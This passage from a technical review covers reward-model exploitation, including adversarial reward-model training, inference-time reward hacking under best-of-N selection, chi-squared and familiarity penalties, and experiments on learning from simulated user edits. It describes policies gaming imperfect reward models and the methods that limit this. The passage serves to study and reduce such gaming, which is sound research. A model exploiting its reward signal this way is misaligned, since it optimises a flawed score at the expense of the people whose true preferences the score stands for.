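Xu and colleagues also tested the preference-based version of the χ² method that Huang and colleagues proposed. It had a win rate of 39.2 per cent on summaries, close to DPO's 38.8, and scored 92.8 on the reviews, below DPO. It showed no advantage over the KL penalty alone in these tests, although they had to write their own implementation.

A different kind of adversarial training searches for responses that fool the reward model and adds them to its training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports that this makes reward models harder to exploit and improves the policies trained on them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds similar benefits with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language-model judge preferred the policies trained with the more robust reward models, and those policies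 also tended to stay closer to the reference. Neither method uses a set of plausible functions, and neither bounds the errors that its search misses.

### Selecting among sampled responses

A system can also apply pessimism when it answers, without training a new policy. In best-of-N sampling, it draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the lowest estimated cost. In the four-response example, the true expected cost falls from 0.44 at N = 1 to 0.24 at N = 28, then rises to 0.58 at N = 512, because D now appears in 64 per cent of the sets of 512 responses and always has the lowest estimated cost. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of selection methods, the true reward inevitably improves at first and then declines. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the selection strength at which the true reward peaks.

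*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) instead uses rejection sampling to apply a χ² penalty. With the penalty's weight set to β, the policy that minimises estimated cost is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, λ − f̂(x,y))/β,

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 0.05, λ is 0.474 in the four-response example. The system draws responses from π_ref and accepts each with a probability proportional to λ − f̂: always for D, 58 per cent of the time for C, 16 per cent for B and never for A. It accepts about one draw in ten. D makes up only 1.9 per cent of the accepted responses, and the true expected cost is 0.30.

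Extra draws bring the system closer to this fixed policy, so they don't increase D's share. In the paper's experiments, best-of-N got worse as N grew, but the χ² method did not. As in training, the χ² penalty replaces the confidence set, and the guarantee depends on choosing the penalty's weight well.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that this method is too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The prediction error on a new response indicates how unfamiliar that response is, and they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward.

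Their experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of reasoning problems. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other two sets are MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics, and BBH-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512, both in per cent.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
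|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward minus unfamiliarity | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, the system performs best without the reward, so the gain there comes from avoiding a bad reward model. Familiarity may also partly reflect formatting. In the example Yu and colleagues discuss, the rejected response is wrong and lacks the required answer format, while the selected one is correct and follows it.

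Prediction error does not bound the reward model's error, and a more accurate predictor does not necessarily help. Larger predictors matched the features better but led to slightly worse selections, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well. Yu and colleagues prove an improvement over best-of-N only in a simplified linear setting.

### Experiments with simulated user edits

Misra and colleagues used edit logs directly in their experiments but did not run their cost-based policy, so the experiments do not test f̄ or any approximation to it.

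The experiments used two tasks from Gao and colleagues, summarising articles and writing emails based on them. Each article came from one of four domains, and each domain had user preferences, such as "question answering style" or "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, saw neither the preferences nor the name of the domain. Qwen 3 32B played the user and edited the drafts to suit the preferences.

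A strong user acted on every preference for the domain, while a weak user acted on a random selection in each round. With each kind of user, Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 logged summaries and 10,000 emails. They then trained the assistant in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning imitates the edited texts.
- DPO treats each edited text as preferable to the original draft.
- The early ensemble adds the DPO and imitation losses together, with a weight on the imitation loss.

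The test lasted 200 rounds and always used a strong user. During it, a late ensemble chose among these three policies. The table gives the mean edit distance per response token, averaged over three seeds. The column headings name the user who produced the training log. The published gap is a method's largest difference from the best method across the four settings. The last column gives this gap calculated from the averages in the table.

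| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Published gap | Gap from averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| Fine-tuning on edits | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 | 0.577 | 0.572 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| Early ensemble | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
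| Late ensemble | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 | 0.159 | 0.084 |

Misra and colleagues don't explain why the two gap columns differ. They may have found the largest gap for each seed and then averaged those gaps, which would raise the figure for methods whose results vary between seeds. The two ensembles are practically tied on the published figures. The early ensemble has a lower cost than the late one in three of the four settings, but it does poorly on emails from weak users.

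Training with DPO produced worse summaries than no training when the log came from strong users. The early ensemble sometimes confused the domains, such as by writing questions and answers for an article whose reader wanted foreshadowing and emojis. Both methods tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues trimmed repetitive endings from every method's output. They also chose training settings by how well each model predicted held-out edits, which may not identify the model that users will edit least.

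To test whether the results depended on the simulated user, they repeated the test with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in that role, without retraining the assistant.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.850 | 0.856 | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0.665 |
| Fine-tuning on edits | 0.489 | 0.770 | 0.338 | 0.387 | 0.512 |
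| DPO | 0.965 | 0.780 | 0.296 | 0.305 | 0.781 |
| Early ensemble | 0.185 | 0.258 | 0.241 | 0.400 | 0.096 |
| Late ensemble | 0.251 | 0.340 | 0.312 | 0.343 | 0.086 |

Every cost fell, including the untrained assistant's, so the new user edited less. The ranking of the methods stayed mostly the same, which is some evidence that the trained policies had not merely adapted to Qwen's way of editing, although both users were language models.

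### How the late ensemble chooses

The late ensemble first tries each policy once. In round t, it then chooses the policy with the lowest value of

average observed cost − α√(log t / N),

where N is the number of times it has used that policy. This is an upper-confidence rule, written for costs. Like other learners that collect new data, it is optimistic about the options it has tried least.

Suppose that after 100 rounds the early ensemble has averaged 30 edited tokens over 60 uses, fine-tuning 80 over 25 uses, and DPO 150 over 15 uses. With α = 150, the three values are about −12, 16 and 67, so the rule chooses the early ensemble again. While a policy goes unused, its value falls slowly as t grows, so the rule will eventually try it again.

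Misra and colleagues set α to 150, roughly the untrained model's average edit cost, without tuning it. This value suits costs counted in tokens. With costs near 1, as in their tables, the rule would use the three policies almost equally, and its average on summaries from strong users would be about 0.61. The actual average is 0.277, so they probably applied the rule to token counts and normalised the results afterwards.

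On emails from strong users, the late ensemble's average cost of 0.420 is higher than that of any policy it can choose. Its expected cost cannot exceed that of its worst member, so chance must account for some of this result. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.11. The late ensemble also has an advantage in this comparison, because it receives the cost of every test round so far, while the other methods receive no feedback during the test. It can still do worse than using the best policy throughout, as Misra and colleagues point out, because it uses the other policies in some rounds.

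The general algorithm includes the cost-based policy among its candidates. A team could add an approximate version of that policy and test over a few hundred rounds whether users edit its drafts less.

### Imitation, preferences or costs

Misra and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for each use of the log. For imitation and preferences, they assume that users' edits satisfy

q(y′|x,y)/q(y|x,y′) = π*(y′|x)/π*(y|x),

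where π* is again the Gibbs policy for the true costs. In words, users change y into y′ more often than the reverse if π* favours y′. They also assume that users turn any draft into the best response with probability at least γ. Together, these assumptions imply that users sometimes change the best response into a worse one, which a careful user might never do.

Imitation learns the distribution of edited texts. One round of editing reduces the distance between the assistant's policy and π* to at most 1 − γ times its original value. If γ = 0.6 and the original distance is 0.5, the edited texts are within 0.2 of π*. More data helps the learner reproduce the edited texts but does not remove the remaining distance.

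| Use of the log | Error that can remain with unlimited data | What the log must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating edits | Proportional to (1 − γ) times the distance from π_ref to π* | No extra coverage |
| Preferences | None | Every policy the learner might choose |
| Costs with pessimism | None | Only π* |

The preference guarantee can require a very large log if policies may move far from π_ref, because the required log size grows exponentially with the largest allowed change in log-probability. The cost guarantee makes no assumption about how users edit, but it requires realizability and a cost class with a small eluder dimension.

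The experiments agree with the theory about imitation. On summaries, fine-tuning cut the cost to 0.538 with logs from strong users but barely reduced it with logs from weak users, whose edits leave a draft further from the ideal. The guarantee for learning from preferences does not depend on γ, and on emails DPO did equally well with logs from strong and weak users. The theory doesn't predict DPO's worse result on summaries with logs from strong users.

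According to Misra and colleagues, learning from costs should need the least data when imitation leaves a large error, preference coverage is poor, the log covers π* well and the cost function is simple, such as a linear function of a few features. An assistant whose users fix only the worst sentence might meet these conditions if it produces varied drafts and the amount of editing depends mainly on length and tone. This ranking comes from comparing upper bounds, so the actual ranking could differ.

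The logs in these experiments would not suit learning from observed costs well. Because the assistant used greedy decoding, the logs never contain the costs of two different drafts for the same request, so a cost model would have to infer the difference from other requests. If the assistant instead sampled its drafts at random and recorded their probabilities, the logs would contain responses that a better policy might choose, and the team could estimate how well the logs cover those responses.
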